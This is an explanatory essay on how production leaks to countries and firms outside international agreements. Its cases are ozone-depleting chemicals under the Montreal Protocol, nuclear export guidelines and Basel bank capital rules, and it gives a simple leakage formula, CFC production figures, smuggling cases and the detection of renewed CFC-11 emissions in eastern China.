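# Producers outside an agreement: how leakage weakened rules on CFCs, nuclear exports and banks, and what it means for AI accords

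## Agreements that reach firms through governments, and how business escapes them

Governments negotiate many international agreements that work only if private firms, such as chemical makers, reactor suppliers and banks, change what they do. When some countries stay outside an agreement, or apply its rules late, firms there can take over business that firms elsewhere have given up. Economists call this leakage. It occurred under rules on ozone-depleting chemicals, nuclear exports and bank capital, and it would occur again under any accord on artificial intelligence (AI) that some developers or countries declined to join.

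### From treaty to firm

In agreements of this kind, states usually accept an obligation towards each other, and each state then makes a law or regulation that binds the companies on its territory. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), for example, covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere and which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans and for cleaning electronics. Each party (a state that has accepted the agreement) must "ensure" that its national production and consumption of CFCs stay within set levels. The treaty sets no figures for individual companies, so American regulators set their own. *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lists an allowance for each company that made CFCs in 1986. For one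 variety, CFC-11, DuPont's allowance was 33,830,000 kilograms and Allied-Signal's was 23,082,358.

Governments choose how to carry out an agreement, and their methods vary. McDonald (1989) described several in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, a report for the US Department of Energy. Japan licensed production, imports and exports, and gave tax breaks to businesses that installed equipment to reduce emissions. The European Economic Community (EEC) capped its manufacturers and persuaded aerosol producers to promise a 90% cut by the end of 1990. Canada proposed bans on particular uses, such as CFC-blown food containers. A government could also limit the supply and leave it to go to the buyers willing to pay the most.

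A government can license or fine a chemical plant on its own territory, but it generally has little hold over one abroad, whatever method it uses. A state can therefore comply fully while the activity it restricts continues elsewhere. European trade in CFCs shows how this could happen. In McDonald's figures, the EEC made about 376,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1987 and exported about 110,000 of them, nearly 30%. If the EEC met its production limit by giving up some of those exports, a customer in a country outside the treaty could buy the same refrigerant from a producer that was also outside it. The chemical would still end up in the atmosphere, and nobody would have broken a rule. The Protocol's separate limit on consumption would not cover the sale either, because consumption is defined as a party's production plus imports minus exports, and no party would have made or imported this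 chemical.

### Three regimes

The Montreal Protocol originally restricted eight chemicals: five CFCs and three halons (used in fire extinguishers). From July 1989 each party had to hold its CFC production and consumption to 1986 levels, then cut them to 80% of those levels by July 1993 and 50% by July 1998, though the parties later replaced this schedule with a phase-out. The burden fell on a small number of chemical companies, in the United States chiefly DuPont, Allied Signal and Pennwalt, and through them on the makers of refrigerators, foams and electronics. According to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Director of the United Nations Environment Programme* (1989), the 29 countries and the EEC that had joined by the end of 1988 accounted for 83% of estimated world consumption. World consumption in 1986 was about 1.14 million tonnes, so countries using roughly 190,000 tonnes a year, including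 China and India, were still outside. The Protocol is legally binding on all its parties, including developing countries with low consumption, which have ten extra years to comply under Article 5.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) restricts nuclear-related exports. Seven states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975, the year after India exploded a nuclear device, and the enlarged group published its guidelines in 1978. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circulates the group's description of itself, most recently in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The guidelines cover nuclear material, reactors, and plants for enriching or reprocessing fuel. In 1992 the members extended them to dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses, and agreed to make full-scope safeguards (international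 inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear activities, not only of the item sold) a condition of significant new exports to states without nuclear weapons. Firms that build reactors, make fuel or sell specialised equipment must meet the guidelines to get an export licence. Argentina joined as a supplier only in 1994, South Africa in 1995, Brazil in 1996 and China in 2004. The guidelines are not legally binding. Members promise to apply them through national legislation, and each government decides on its own licence applications.

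The Basel standards limit how much a bank can lend on a given amount of its owners' money. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten industrial countries set up a committee of bank supervisors at the end of 1974. Its 1988 accord called for banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. A bank with 8 million dollars of capital could then hold at most 100 million dollars of fully weighted loans. The rules are meant for internationally active banks. The committee's members at first came from only a dozen countries, but according to the committee's own history, virtually all countries with active international banks eventually adopted the accord. The committee's charter says its decisions have no legal force, but members commit themselves to putting the standards into domestic rules on time (Basel Committee, 2018).

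A Basel ratio or an NSG condition binds a bank or an exporter as firmly as the CFC allowance bound DuPont, once a national regulator has written it into its rules. The informality of the Basel and NSG agreements matters more to governments, which can postpone or soften a standard without breaking a treaty.

### What counts as leakage

An agreement can fall short in several ways that are easy to confuse. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, a 1999 article on environmental treaties, Barrett starts from the legal principle that a country must comply only with treaties to which it is a party. Non-compliance therefore means that a party breaks rules it has accepted. A state that stays out, or leaves after giving proper notice, breaks no rule, and this is called non-participation.

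Russia is an example of the former. When it threatened not to comply with the Montreal Protocol, the other parties threatened, mostly implicitly, to restrict trade with it, and by Barrett's account the threat worked. Such episodes are unusual, and Barrett calls the general record of compliance "exemplary". But that record is hard to interpret, because states may comply out of fear for their reputations, or they may sign only what they would have been happy to do anyway. Barrett objects that both explanations either ignore the question of who joins or confuse it with the question of who complies.

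Getting governments to join a treaty and getting them to comply are linked problems. A party that cheats can gain at most what it would have gained by staying out. If the other parties can credibly threaten a punishment large enough to deter staying out, the same threat deters cheating on that scale, and smaller breaches need only smaller punishments, which are more credible. Barrett therefore argues that a treaty that secures participation needs nothing more to secure compliance. This assumes that the other parties can see the cheating, which will not always be so. Even full compliance is little evidence that a treaty has prevented leakage, because the extra production can come from firms whose governments never joined.

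Free riding means benefiting from other states' restraint without doing one's share. A country that stays out of the Protocol and keeps using as many CFCs as before is free riding, even though no customer has changed supplier and no factory has moved. Free riding can also persist when every state joins. Barrett describes treaties that every interested state joins because the obligations are light, so they all do too little. Some states that stay out are not free riders, because they have no interest in the benefit. McDonald thought that China and India were holding back partly to see what help they would get with the switch to other chemicals, which looks more like bargaining over the cost than a settled decision to avoid it.

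Leakage is narrower than free riding. It is the increase in a restricted activity outside an agreement that the restriction inside it causes. If a refrigerator maker in a country outside the agreement loses its European CFC supplier because of the cap, and a local chemical company adds a production line to serve it, that line's output is leakage. In Barrett's words, output and use "will simply shift to non-participants". Leakage therefore undoes part of the members' cut, or all of it in the extreme case, whereas a free rider that carries on as before leaves the cut intact.

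Growth that would have happened anyway is not leakage, but it can look like leakage in production figures. According to an industry survey cited by McDonald, the reporting companies' production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 rose between 1986 and 1987 by 1.1% in the EEC, 1.7% in the United States and 36% in the rest of the world, where it went from 139,000 to 189,000 tonnes. No cap had yet pushed any business out, because governments signed the Protocol only in September 1987 and its first limit took effect in July 1989. The "rest of the world" is also a poor stand-in for the countries outside the treaty. It includes Japan, which made about 73,000 tonnes in 1986 and joined in 1988, and it leaves out producers in China and the Soviet Union, which did not report.

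### Four routes

Business can get away from an agreement by four routes, and a single case may involve more than one.

**Outside firms expand.** A company in a non-party builds or enlarges a plant to serve demand that members' firms no longer meet. Taiwan made no CFCs in 1989, for instance, but McDonald noted that Formosa Plastics planned to start production there that year. (The government had already taken eight CFCs off its list of products that it encouraged local industry to make.)

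**Member firms relocate.** A company based in a member state can move the restricted work to a plant or subsidiary elsewhere. Chemical producers were well placed to do this because ownership already crossed borders. By 1989 a subsidiary of the French group Elf Aquitaine had bought Racon, an American CFC maker, and had bid for Pennwalt, a larger one. The treaty's limits apply by territory, whoever owns the factory. Its drafters evidently saw the danger, since parties must refrain from giving new subsidies, credits, guarantees or insurance for the export of CFC plants or technology to non-parties. The Protocol does allow production to shift from one party to another without causing leakage, because their combined output must stay within their combined limit. Banks can relocate business through foreign branches and subsidiaries, and one of the Basel Committee's first aims was to make sure that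 none of these escaped supervision.

**Buyers switch supplier.** If an outsider has spare capacity, customers can turn to it without anyone building anything new. Nuclear exports are the clearest case. A government that refuses full-scope safeguards cannot buy a reactor from a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) under the ordinary rule, but it can approach a supplier that never accepted the rule. The group has some protection against buyers shopping around among its members. When one member refuses to supply a dual-use item and notifies the others, they must consult it before approving the same sale. An outsider has no such duty. According to the group, almost all of its members' refusals have concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes, so the amount of trade involved may be small even where the danger is large.

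**Late adopters keep looser rules.** A country can belong to an agreement and still offer firms an easier regime for years. The ten-year delay for Article 5 countries makes this possible under the Montreal Protocol. In banking, rich members also delay the rules. Berg, Boivin and Geeroms (2025), in *The quickly fading memory of why and when bank capital is important*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, note that the United Kingdom has put off the final part of the current standards to January 2027, and that in the European Union a floor under the results of banks' own risk models will not bind in full until 2032. Both are members, so "outside" here has to describe business that the limit does not reach, whether or not the state has signed the agreement.

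### What would have happened otherwise

Measuring leakage in any of these cases means comparing the level of the restricted activity outside the agreement with what it would have been there without the agreement. Suppose non-parties' output rises from 100,000 to 130,000 tonnes after members impose a cap. If it would have reached 120,000 tonnes anyway, leakage is 10,000 tonnes, and dividing that by the members' own cut gives the leakage rate. If it would have reached 130,000 tonnes anyway, there is no leakage. Leakage can also occur when outside output stays flat, if that output would otherwise have fallen.

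Measuring leakage always requires estimating what would have happened without the agreement and knowing why firms acted as they did. For example, if Formosa Plastics planned its plant because it expected European and American producers to withdraw, the output counts as leakage, but not if the company was only following demand at home. McDonald recorded the plan but gave no reason for it.

Industry complaints are not conclusive evidence of leakage either. Large European banks, including Santander, BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank, argue that the EU applies the Basel standards too strictly, which puts them at a disadvantage against American rivals. If they were right, business lost to American banks might count as leakage. But Berg and colleagues compared the rules and found that the EU's are, if anything, looser. Large European banks hold capital worth 5.0% of their total assets, against 5.8%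 for large banks in the Americas. The European banks look stronger on risk-weighted measures, but Berg and colleagues attribute this largely to internal models that assign lower risks to the same kinds of loan. European banks do lose market share to large American banks, but for other reasons, and very little of that loss would count as leakage from Basel.

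## What determines how much business moves

When the members of an agreement cap their output of something the whole world buys, its price rises. Some buyers then buy less, and producers outside the agreement make more. The leakage rate depends on how much of the members' cut outside producers replace and how much buyers go without.

### When members limit production

In the simplest model, everyone trades in one world market at one price, and how much business moves depends on three numbers. The first, *s*, is the outsiders' share of world supply before the cap. The second, *e*, is their supply elasticity, the percentage by which they raise output when the price rises by 1%. The third, *d*, is the size of the demand elasticity, the percentage by which buyers everywhere cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%.

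Suppose the world makes 1,000,000 tonnes of a chemical each year and outsiders make 100,000 of them, so *s* is 0.1. Let *e* be 2 and *d* be 0.5. A 1% rise in the price then leads outsiders to make 2% more, or 2,000 tonnes, and buyers to buy 0.5% less, or 5,000 tonnes. So if members cut their output by 7,000 tonnes, the price rises by 1% and outsiders replace 2,000 tonnes of the cut. The leakage rate is two sevenths, or about 29%.

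The general case works in the same way. If world output is *Q*, each 1% on the price brings in *s·e·Q*/100 of new output from outsiders and removes *d·Q*/100 of purchases. The price rises until the two add up to the members' cut. The outsiders' part of that total is the leakage rate, *L*, and since *Q*/100 appears in every term it cancels out:

*L* = *s·e* / (*s·e* + *d*)

Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derived a more general version for oil. It uses the average supply elasticity of all producers, weighted by output. A producer that does not respond to price, such as a member producing at its cap, counts as zero in that average, which is why only *s·e* remains in the formula above. From published studies, Prest and colleagues took an average supply elasticity of 0.42 and an average demand elasticity of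 0.33, which give a leakage rate of 56% for oil withdrawn from the market. Pairing the most extreme estimates they list gives rates from 32% to 82%. Nobody can check the figure directly, because an extra barrel pumped in one country cannot be traced to a well that closed in another.

The formula gives 100% replacement only if buyers ignore the price completely, or if outsiders can supply any amount without the price rising. Prest and colleagues consider both conditions implausible for oil, although critics of production limits sometimes claim that other producers replace every barrel.

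The numbers in the chemical example are illustrative. If *e* is 10 instead of 2, as it might be once outsiders can open new plants, leakage rises from 29% to about 67%. If *e* stays at 2 and the outsiders' share is 40% instead of 10%, leakage is about 62%. A few outsiders who can expand easily can thus cause slightly more leakage than a group four times their size that can't, so a small outside share today is a poor guide to leakage if entry is easy.

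The share that leaks also rises as members make deeper cuts. The formula is accurate only for small cuts, and the Montreal Protocol's original schedule required a 50% cut. If members in the first example halve their output and the elasticities stay the same, the price rises by about 75% and outsiders triple their production. Leakage over the whole cut is then about 46%, compared with the formula's estimate of 29%. Outsiders now hold 40% of the market, so about 62% of a small further cut would leak.

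### When members limit consumption

Members can instead limit how much they use. They then buy less, the world price falls, and outsiders use more. Prest (2022), in *Partners, Not Rivals*, gives the example of fuel economy standards for cars, which make fuel cheaper for drivers in other countries. Prest observes that critics often cite leakage as an objection to limits on fossil fuel production but rarely to limits on consumption, though it weakens both.

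In the model in *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country* (Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues, 2014), the leakage rates for production cuts and consumption cuts always add up to 100%. One country sets its own production and consumption, and everyone else responds to the price. For example, if the country produces 100 fewer tonnes, foreign producers might add 60 and foreign buyers give up 40. If it consumes 100 fewer tonnes instead, foreign buyers use 40 more and foreign producers make 60 fewer. Leakage is then 60% for the production cut and 40% for the consumption cut. (The 29% in the earlier example has no matching rate of this kind because the members' own buyers could also respond to the price.) When foreign producers can enter the market easily, a production limit therefore leaks heavily and a consumption limit leaks little.

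If a country cuts its production and consumption by 100 tonnes each, the rest of the world has as much to buy and sell as before, so the price abroad does not change and leakage is zero. This is the main reason for an agreement to control production and consumption together, as the Montreal Protocol does. According to the United Nations handbook on the treaty, its parties reduced both when they tightened the controls at their second and fourth meetings.

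When a region exports some of its output, however, the same percentage cut removes more tonnes from production than from consumption. By McDonald's figures, the EEC used only about 266,000 of the 376,000 tonnes of CFCs it produced. Halving production would remove 188,000 tonnes, but halving consumption would remove only 133,000. Exports would have to fall by the difference, 55,000 tonnes, which producers outside the treaty could replace.

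A policy that leaks more can still be the better choice. Norway produces about 2% of the world's oil and consumes less than 0.3%. Fæhn and colleagues asked how it could achieve a given cut in global emissions at the lowest cost. They found that about two thirds of the cut should come from producing less oil, even though cuts in production probably leak more than cuts in consumption. Kortum and Weisbach (2025), in *Optimal Unilateral Carbon Policy*, also combine the two approaches for a coalition of countries, with a tax on fossil fuel extraction and a lower tax on imports of energy and goods.

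Goods matter because restricting a material raises costs for the firms that use it. If CFCs become scarce in member countries, their refrigerator makers may lose customers to foreign competitors that still have plenty. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, describes this as a shift of comparative advantage to the countries that do not restrict emissions. *Understanding Carbon Leakage* (Böhringer and Rosendahl, 2026) shows that elasticities affect this kind of leakage and leakage through a falling fuel price in opposite ways. When fuel supply is very elastic, lower demand in member countries hardly reduces the price, so it causes little leakage. But foreign factories can then take over members' business without driving up the price of the fuel they need. Böhringer and Rosendahl find that the two effects reinforce each other, and that the fuel price usually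 matters more in their simulations of EU climate policy.

Controls on a chemical's production and consumption do not necessarily cover goods that contain it. The original text of the Montreal Protocol, published by UNEP, does not count a chemical as a controlled substance if it is already in a manufactured product. So a country that imported refrigerators filled with CFCs would not have to count those CFCs in its own consumption.

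### What the formula leaves out

Three terms cannot describe a whole market. In *A Model of the Model*, Karney, Fullerton and Baylis (2025) used small algebraic models to interpret three large computer models of carbon leakage, and identified seven economic determinants. For agreements that restrict firms, the most important factor missing from the three terms is probably the time it takes to build capacity. Until a new factory opens, outsiders can only run their existing plants harder. Prest and colleagues note that the responses of supply and demand to price are often indistinguishable from zero over a few months and become much larger later. Low leakage in an agreement's first years is therefore weak evidence about later leakage. A shortage that nobody can relieve quickly also produces the largest price rise, which makes building new plants more attractive.

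Leakage then depends largely on whether producers or buyers adapt faster. In the first example, it reached 67% when entry raised *e* to 10. If buyers find alternatives first, so that *d* rises to 2 while *e* stays at 2, leakage is only about 9%.

Members could also pay outsiders not to expand production. Fæhn and colleagues discuss a proposal by Harstad (2012) that a coalition buy the foreign fossil fuel deposits next in line for development and leave them in the ground. They expect practical problems with bargaining and contracts. This approach would be harder still for chemicals, since there is no fixed list of places where somebody might build a plant.

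Relocating also costs money. A chemical company must write off one plant and build another, so it may ignore a small price difference and then move everything once the difference is large enough. A single elasticity describes this badly because it implies a smooth response. A bank that already owns a foreign branch can book loans there, so it will probably move business for a much smaller gain.

The formula also assumes that the outsiders' product is identical to the members'. If it is less pure or less reliable, some buyers will pay extra to stay with their old supplier, and outsiders will gain less from the shortage. Halving the outsiders' response in the first example reduces leakage from 29% to about 17%. But a gap in quality can close, and how fast outside developers could catch up would be important for an AI accord.

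Some of the production on outsiders' territory may belong to firms that follow their home rules abroad, either because their home government requires it or because they find it simpler to work to one standard everywhere. These firms will not expand to fill the gap, so their output should not be counted in *s*. If they own half of a 40% outside share, leakage is about 44% rather than 62%.

A very large outside producer may not respond to price in the usual way. In their main case, Fæhn and colleagues treat OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, as a strategic player that maximises its income, but they also consider what happens if it targets a price or a level of output. If OPEC held the price constant, it would have to replace every barrel that other countries withdrew, and leakage would be 100%. If it held its output constant, it would replace none of them, and only smaller producers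 would add to supply.

Leaked output can also do more or less harm than the output it replaces. Prest and colleagues estimate that a barrel from Canada's oil sands causes emissions equivalent to about 650 kilograms of carbon dioxide, from extraction to final use, compared with an average of 520 for oil in general. If ordinary oil replaced a little over half of each barrel from the oil sands, emissions would still fall by about 350 kilograms per barrel, more than half the original amount.

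Substitutes reduce leakage in two ways. They make it easier for buyers to give up the restricted product when its price rises, which increases *d*. And if a substitute becomes cheaper or better than the original, buyers in outside countries may switch too, even though no rule requires it. Production of the restricted product there could then fall below what it would have been without the agreement. The formula leaves out this second effect because it covers only how buyers respond to the restricted product's price.

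Prest and colleagues add two qualifications, using electric cars as their example. Lower demand for oil may leave producers better able to respond to a price rise, so *e* could increase along with *d*, and the leakage rate could rise or fall. Substitutes can also do some harm. An electric car charged from the American grid causes about a quarter of a petrol car's emissions per mile.

### When members ban trade with outsiders

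Under a two-way trade ban, members neither buy the restricted product from outsiders nor sell it to them, so the world market splits in two. The members' cap still raises the price at home, but outside firms cannot sell there, so the higher price gives them no reason to expand. In the formula, the members' cut no longer triggers the response *s·e*, and leakage through the world price drops to zero. A ban on exports alone would not prevent this leakage, because outside firms could still sell to the members' customers.

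The ban can itself cause some leakage if outsiders used to import from members. Suppose outsiders in the first example use 150,000 tonnes a year, making 100,000 themselves and buying 50,000 from members. When those imports stop, the price outside rises by about 18%, and outside firms raise their output to roughly 138,000 tonnes, replacing about three quarters of the lost imports. But if members have also halved their own output, from 900,000 to 450,000 tonnes, total leakage is only about 9% of their cut, compared with 46% under open trade.

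Members could instead keep trade open and adjust prices at the border, with a charge on imports and a rebate for exporters. Barrett argues that such a scheme can neutralise leakage but does not stop free riding. In the 1999 article, he pointed out that a trade ban can put more pressure on outsiders to join, particularly once many countries have joined.

Business can still move in several ways despite the ban. Members' companies can relocate to serve customers in outside countries, and the ban does not affect parties with a later timetable. Outside manufacturers can use the chemical to make goods and sell them to members, unless the ban covers those goods too. Smuggling also becomes more profitable as the price gap between the two markets widens. In the example, the chemical would cost about three times as much inside the agreement as outside it.

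## Where CFC production grew while others cut back

From 1986 to 1992, CFC production nearly tripled in China, India and South Korea, which spent most of that period outside the Montreal Protocol, while it fell by half in the developed countries that had joined. But annual production in the three countries combined rose by only about 26,000 tonnes, compared with a cut of about 474,000 tonnes in the developed countries. Even if the treaty had caused all of this growth, leakage would have offset only about 5% of the cut.

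### Production before and after joining

These figures come from UNEP's *The Reporting of Data by the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1994), which compiles governments' reports to the treaty's secretariat. They are in ozone-weighted tonnes. The secretariat multiplies the weight of each CFC by its power to destroy ozone compared with CFC-11, so a tonne of CFC-113 counts as 0.8 tonnes.

| | Joined | Production, 1986 | Production, 1992 | Consumption, 1986 | Consumption, 1992 |
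|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (including Taiwan) | June 1991 | 11,540 | 24,941 | 29,237 | 57,045 |
| India | June 1992 | 2,202 | 6,097 | 2,202 | 4,501 |
| South Korea | 1992 | 1,405 | 9,686 | 8,529 | 19,605 |
| Developed countries reporting both years | various | 905,709 | 431,232 | 828,743 | 350,359 |

The last row leaves out Russia, which did not report for 1992, so the developed countries' real cut was probably larger.

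Growth before a country joined took place outside the agreement, but Article 5 countries could legally expand production for years after joining. China joined on 14 June 1991, according to UNEP's list of ratifications. It made 26,018 tonnes of CFCs that year and slightly less in 1992, so all the growth in the table had happened by the year it joined. India joined on 19 June 1992, according to Chronicle India's *Ratification of Kigali Amendment to Montreal Protocol*. It reported nothing for 1991, and its 1992 figure covers about six months before it joined and six months after.

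South Korea had joined the Montreal Protocol by August 1992, when UNEP's *The Reporting of Data by the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1992) appeared, but at first it did not get the ten-year delay allowed to developing countries. A developing country qualified only if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person, and South Korea consumed 0.44 kilograms per person of CFCs alone in 1992. The secretariat moved it into the Article 5 group, which was entitled to the delay, by July 1994, after its consumption had dropped below the limit.

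Taiwan never joined the Montreal Protocol in its own right, and China's reports include its production without giving a separate figure. McDonald found no CFC production there in 1989, only the plan by Formosa Plastics. Any production in Taiwan by 1992 is therefore an unknown part of the 13,400-tonne increase in China's total.

### How much of the growth was leakage

All three countries were using more CFCs, so some of the extra output would have appeared without any treaty. In China, rising domestic demand seems to explain most of the increase. China's net imports, which equal consumption minus production under the Protocol's definition of consumption, grew from about 17,700 tonnes in 1986 to 32,100 in 1992. If Chinese factories had been replacing foreign suppliers on a large scale, imports would probably have fallen.

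South Korea replaced some of its imports with domestic production, making 16% of the CFCs it used in 1986 and 49% in 1992. Much of the change came quickly. Its output of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), and the OECD thought it could probably have become self-sufficient. India reported that it made exactly as much CFC as it used in 1986. By 1992 it made about 1,600 tonnes more than it used, so it exported roughly a quarter of its output.

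A better estimate of leakage therefore leaves out production that only kept up with demand at home. If each country had continued to make the same share of the CFCs it used as in 1986, the three would have produced about 30,200 tonnes in 1992. They produced 40,700. The difference of 10,500 tonnes, more than half of it from South Korea, is about 2% of the developed countries' cut.

This estimate could be too high, since a fast-growing industrial country may well build its own chemical plants whatever other countries agree. It could also be too low if some of the demand moved as well, for example because electronics firms expanded in South Korea when CFCs became harder to get elsewhere. But even the whole increase in CFC consumption in the three countries, about 41,000 tonnes, was less than 9% of the fall in the developed countries.

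The rates are low partly because the outsiders produced so little at the start. China, India and South Korea made less than 2% of the CFCs that governments reported for 1986, so they could triple their output and still replace little of what other countries cut. With an outside share of 1.6%, the formula in the previous section gives a leakage rate of about 6% for the elasticities in its first example, but about 24% if outsiders can open new plants easily. CFC production outside the treaty did grow in response, but much less than a 24% rate would imply.

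Developing countries that joined the treaty earlier provide a comparison, because they too were free to expand production for ten years. UNEP found that between 1986 and 1990 CFC production fell by 16% in Brazil and 8% in Venezuela, and rose by 10% in Mexico. Argentina's production fell by 70% between 1986 and 1992. CFC consumption was also falling in Brazil and Venezuela, so weaker demand, rather than treaty membership, probably explains much of the contrast with Asia.

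Some published figures make growth outside the treaty look larger or smaller than it was. A table in the OECD study shows consumption rising between 1986 and 1994 by 95% in China, 193% in India and 15% in South Korea. These figures include halons, cover use rather than production, and continue for two or three years after each country joined. The South Korean figure also leaves out a peak in 1992, when combined consumption of CFCs and halons reached about 27,100 tonnes, well over twice the 1986 level, before halving by 1994. An early count in India Environment Portal's *Drop in consumption level of CFCs, halons* understates growth in developing countries because it excludes China and India. It puts that growth at only 2% of the industrialised countries' reduction.

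### Why so few producers relocated

CFC output outside the treaty seems to have grown without producers moving there from member countries. The OECD reported very few documented cases of producers relocating to escape the controls. It took this as evidence that the bans on trade with non-parties, the fund that paid developing countries' costs, and other efforts to bring countries into the treaty had worked. A company has little reason to move if nearly every country is going to join, or if it can't sell its product back to the countries it left.

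The same record would appear if few companies had wanted to move in the first place, and there are several reasons to think few did. The most important is that demand for CFCs was falling. In 1990 the Protocol still allowed developed countries their full 1986 levels, yet UNEP reported that consumption had already fallen by 34% in the countries with complete data, which did not include the European Community. The treaty's limit was not yet constraining these countries, so it can hardly have created much unmet demand for outsiders to supply. National rules were often stricter and may have caused some shortages, but many buyers were switching to alternatives.

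Substitutes arrived faster and cost less than industry had predicted. DuPont announced in October 1986 that alternatives could be on sale in volume within about five years if it had the right incentives. In 1989 it expected methods that used no fluorocarbons to replace about a third of CFC use by 2000, and in 1993 it expected them to replace about half. Electronics firms redesigned their products so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, which saved Texas Instruments more than $300,000 a year. A manufacturer that has made such a change no longer needs CFCs, however cheap they are abroad.

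Producers could also supply developing countries without moving production abroad. The Protocol let plants in developed countries exceed their limits by up to 15% of baseline production to meet developing countries' basic needs. A new factory abroad would have had to compete with these plants, which had probably already recovered much of their cost, in a market the whole industry expected to shrink.

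The United Kingdom told UNEP that its CFC producers and its export credit agency had promised not to transfer production technology to countries outside the treaty. Such promises may have prevented some relocation of production, but probably not everywhere, since New Zealand reported that it had found no effective way to discourage exports of the technology.

Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in January 1990, and that year South Korea's output jumped from about a third of its consumption to about half. The ban closed an export market, but it did not stop a country from making CFCs for its own use. It may even have encouraged domestic production, if buyers expected parties to stop selling to them later as well.

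The lack of relocation is therefore weak evidence that the trade bans worked. Even without the bans, established producers probably would not have moved, because they were losing business to other products rather than to CFC plants abroad. A greater danger was that countries outside the agreement would expand production for their own growing markets. South Korea's production rose almost sevenfold in six years, and China and India had far more people who did not yet own a refrigerator. If those countries had stayed out through the 1990s, their output could have offset much more of the cuts made elsewhere.

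### Smuggling between parties

By the mid-1990s nearly all the major producers had joined, but their deadlines differed. Developed countries had to end almost all CFC production and consumption by the end of 1995. Developing countries did not have to freeze theirs until 1999 or stop until 2010. China could therefore legally keep expanding production, and by 1997 it made about a third of the world's output of ozone-depleting chemicals, mainly because other large producers had stopped.

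The two timetables created an opportunity for smugglers. Owners of old refrigerators and car air conditioners in rich countries still needed CFCs to refill them, and converting the equipment or buying a replacement chemical cost more than buying CFCs on the black market. The OECD quoted one estimate that illegal trade came to 20,000 tonnes a year, almost as much as the combined increase in annual production in China, India and South Korea between 1986 and 1992. The estimate is rough because smugglers don't report their sales, and the OECD did not explain how it was calculated.

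Smuggling counts as leakage only when the American ban causes extra production elsewhere, as when someone makes CFCs in a country without a binding limit to sell them illegally in Florida. If the smuggler sells from an old stockpile, the ban has caused no new production, though the chemical may reach the atmosphere sooner. An unknown share of the 20,000 tonnes came from old stockpiles.

Some of the supply came from countries that had missed their own deadlines. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) describes the submissions that the compliance committee received in 1995 about Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine, all of which expected to break the rules. Russia worried the other parties most because it had a large CFC industry. It was in breach in 1996, although from July of that year it limited its exports to Article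 5 countries and its former Soviet neighbours.

Smugglers could pass off illegal CFCs as legal trade in several ways. The Protocol did not count recycled CFCs towards a country's limits, so a dealer could label new CFCs as recycled and import them openly. An inspector who tested the cylinder's contents would find the chemical named on the label. Other dealers declared that a cargo was only passing through a port on its way to a developing country, then sold it locally. American prosecutors sometimes used tax law instead of environmental law. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025) describes a 1996 case of a $22 million fraud over the excise tax on CFC-12.

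In 1997 the parties agreed that each must license all imports and exports of the controlled chemicals, whether new, used or recycled. They also banned any country still making a chemical after its deadline from exporting used or recycled supplies of it. The ban was meant to stop such countries from exporting new CFCs falsely labelled as used or recycled, and it left them to meet more of their own needs from recycled stock.

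The licensing rule did not require an exporting country to notify the importing country and wait for its consent, and the parties rejected a proposal to ban trade with those that failed to set up a licensing system. Illegal trade continued, and the Environmental Investigation Agency estimated that by 2005 it had reached 10–20% of legal trade in ozone-depleting chemicals.

Many of the gaps remained twenty years later. In 2025 the treaty's secretariat reviewed 100 national licensing systems. Only 70 explicitly required a licence for exports, although the Protocol makes one mandatory. About a quarter covered goods in transit, and 29 issued a separate licence for each shipment. A country has to report only that it has a system, and nobody checks whether the system works. Governments could detect missing shipments by comparing exporters' records with importers', but every year since 2019 about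 80 parties have failed to report where their imports came from.

### The return of CFC-11

The most serious known breach of the CFC ban took place within countries rather than across their borders. On 1 July 2007, two and a half years before the treaty's deadline, China shut five of its six remaining CFC and halon plants (UNEP, *China Closes Ozone Depleting Chemical Plants*, 2007). By then, reported world production of CFC-11 had fallen almost to zero. The only large remaining source should have been old equipment and insulating foam, which release the gas slowly over decades.

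Scientists discovered the new production by measuring the air. CFC-11 lasts for about half a century in the atmosphere, so once emissions have nearly stopped, its concentration should fall at a fairly predictable rate. In 2018 researchers reported in *Nature* that since 2013 the concentration had fallen only half as fast as in the previous decade. Dialogue Earth's *Ozone depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty* gives their estimate of the extra emissions as almost 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000. That is about 1% of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986.

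Measurements from remote sites could show that someone was releasing CFC-11, but not exactly where. Stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma were better placed, because winds carry polluted air to them from eastern China. Researchers combined readings from these stations with wind models and found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise, and most of it came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The origin of the rest of the global rise is uncertain, because many other parts of the world have too few monitoring stations.

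In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency identified eight companies in four Chinese provinces that used CFC-11 to make plastic foam, mostly for insulating buildings, according to BusinessGreen's *Mysterious emissions of banned greenhouse gas traced to Chinese factories*. Foam holds much of its CFC-11 for years, so factories must have made more of the gas than the extra emissions alone would suggest, and some of what is still in the foam will escape later.

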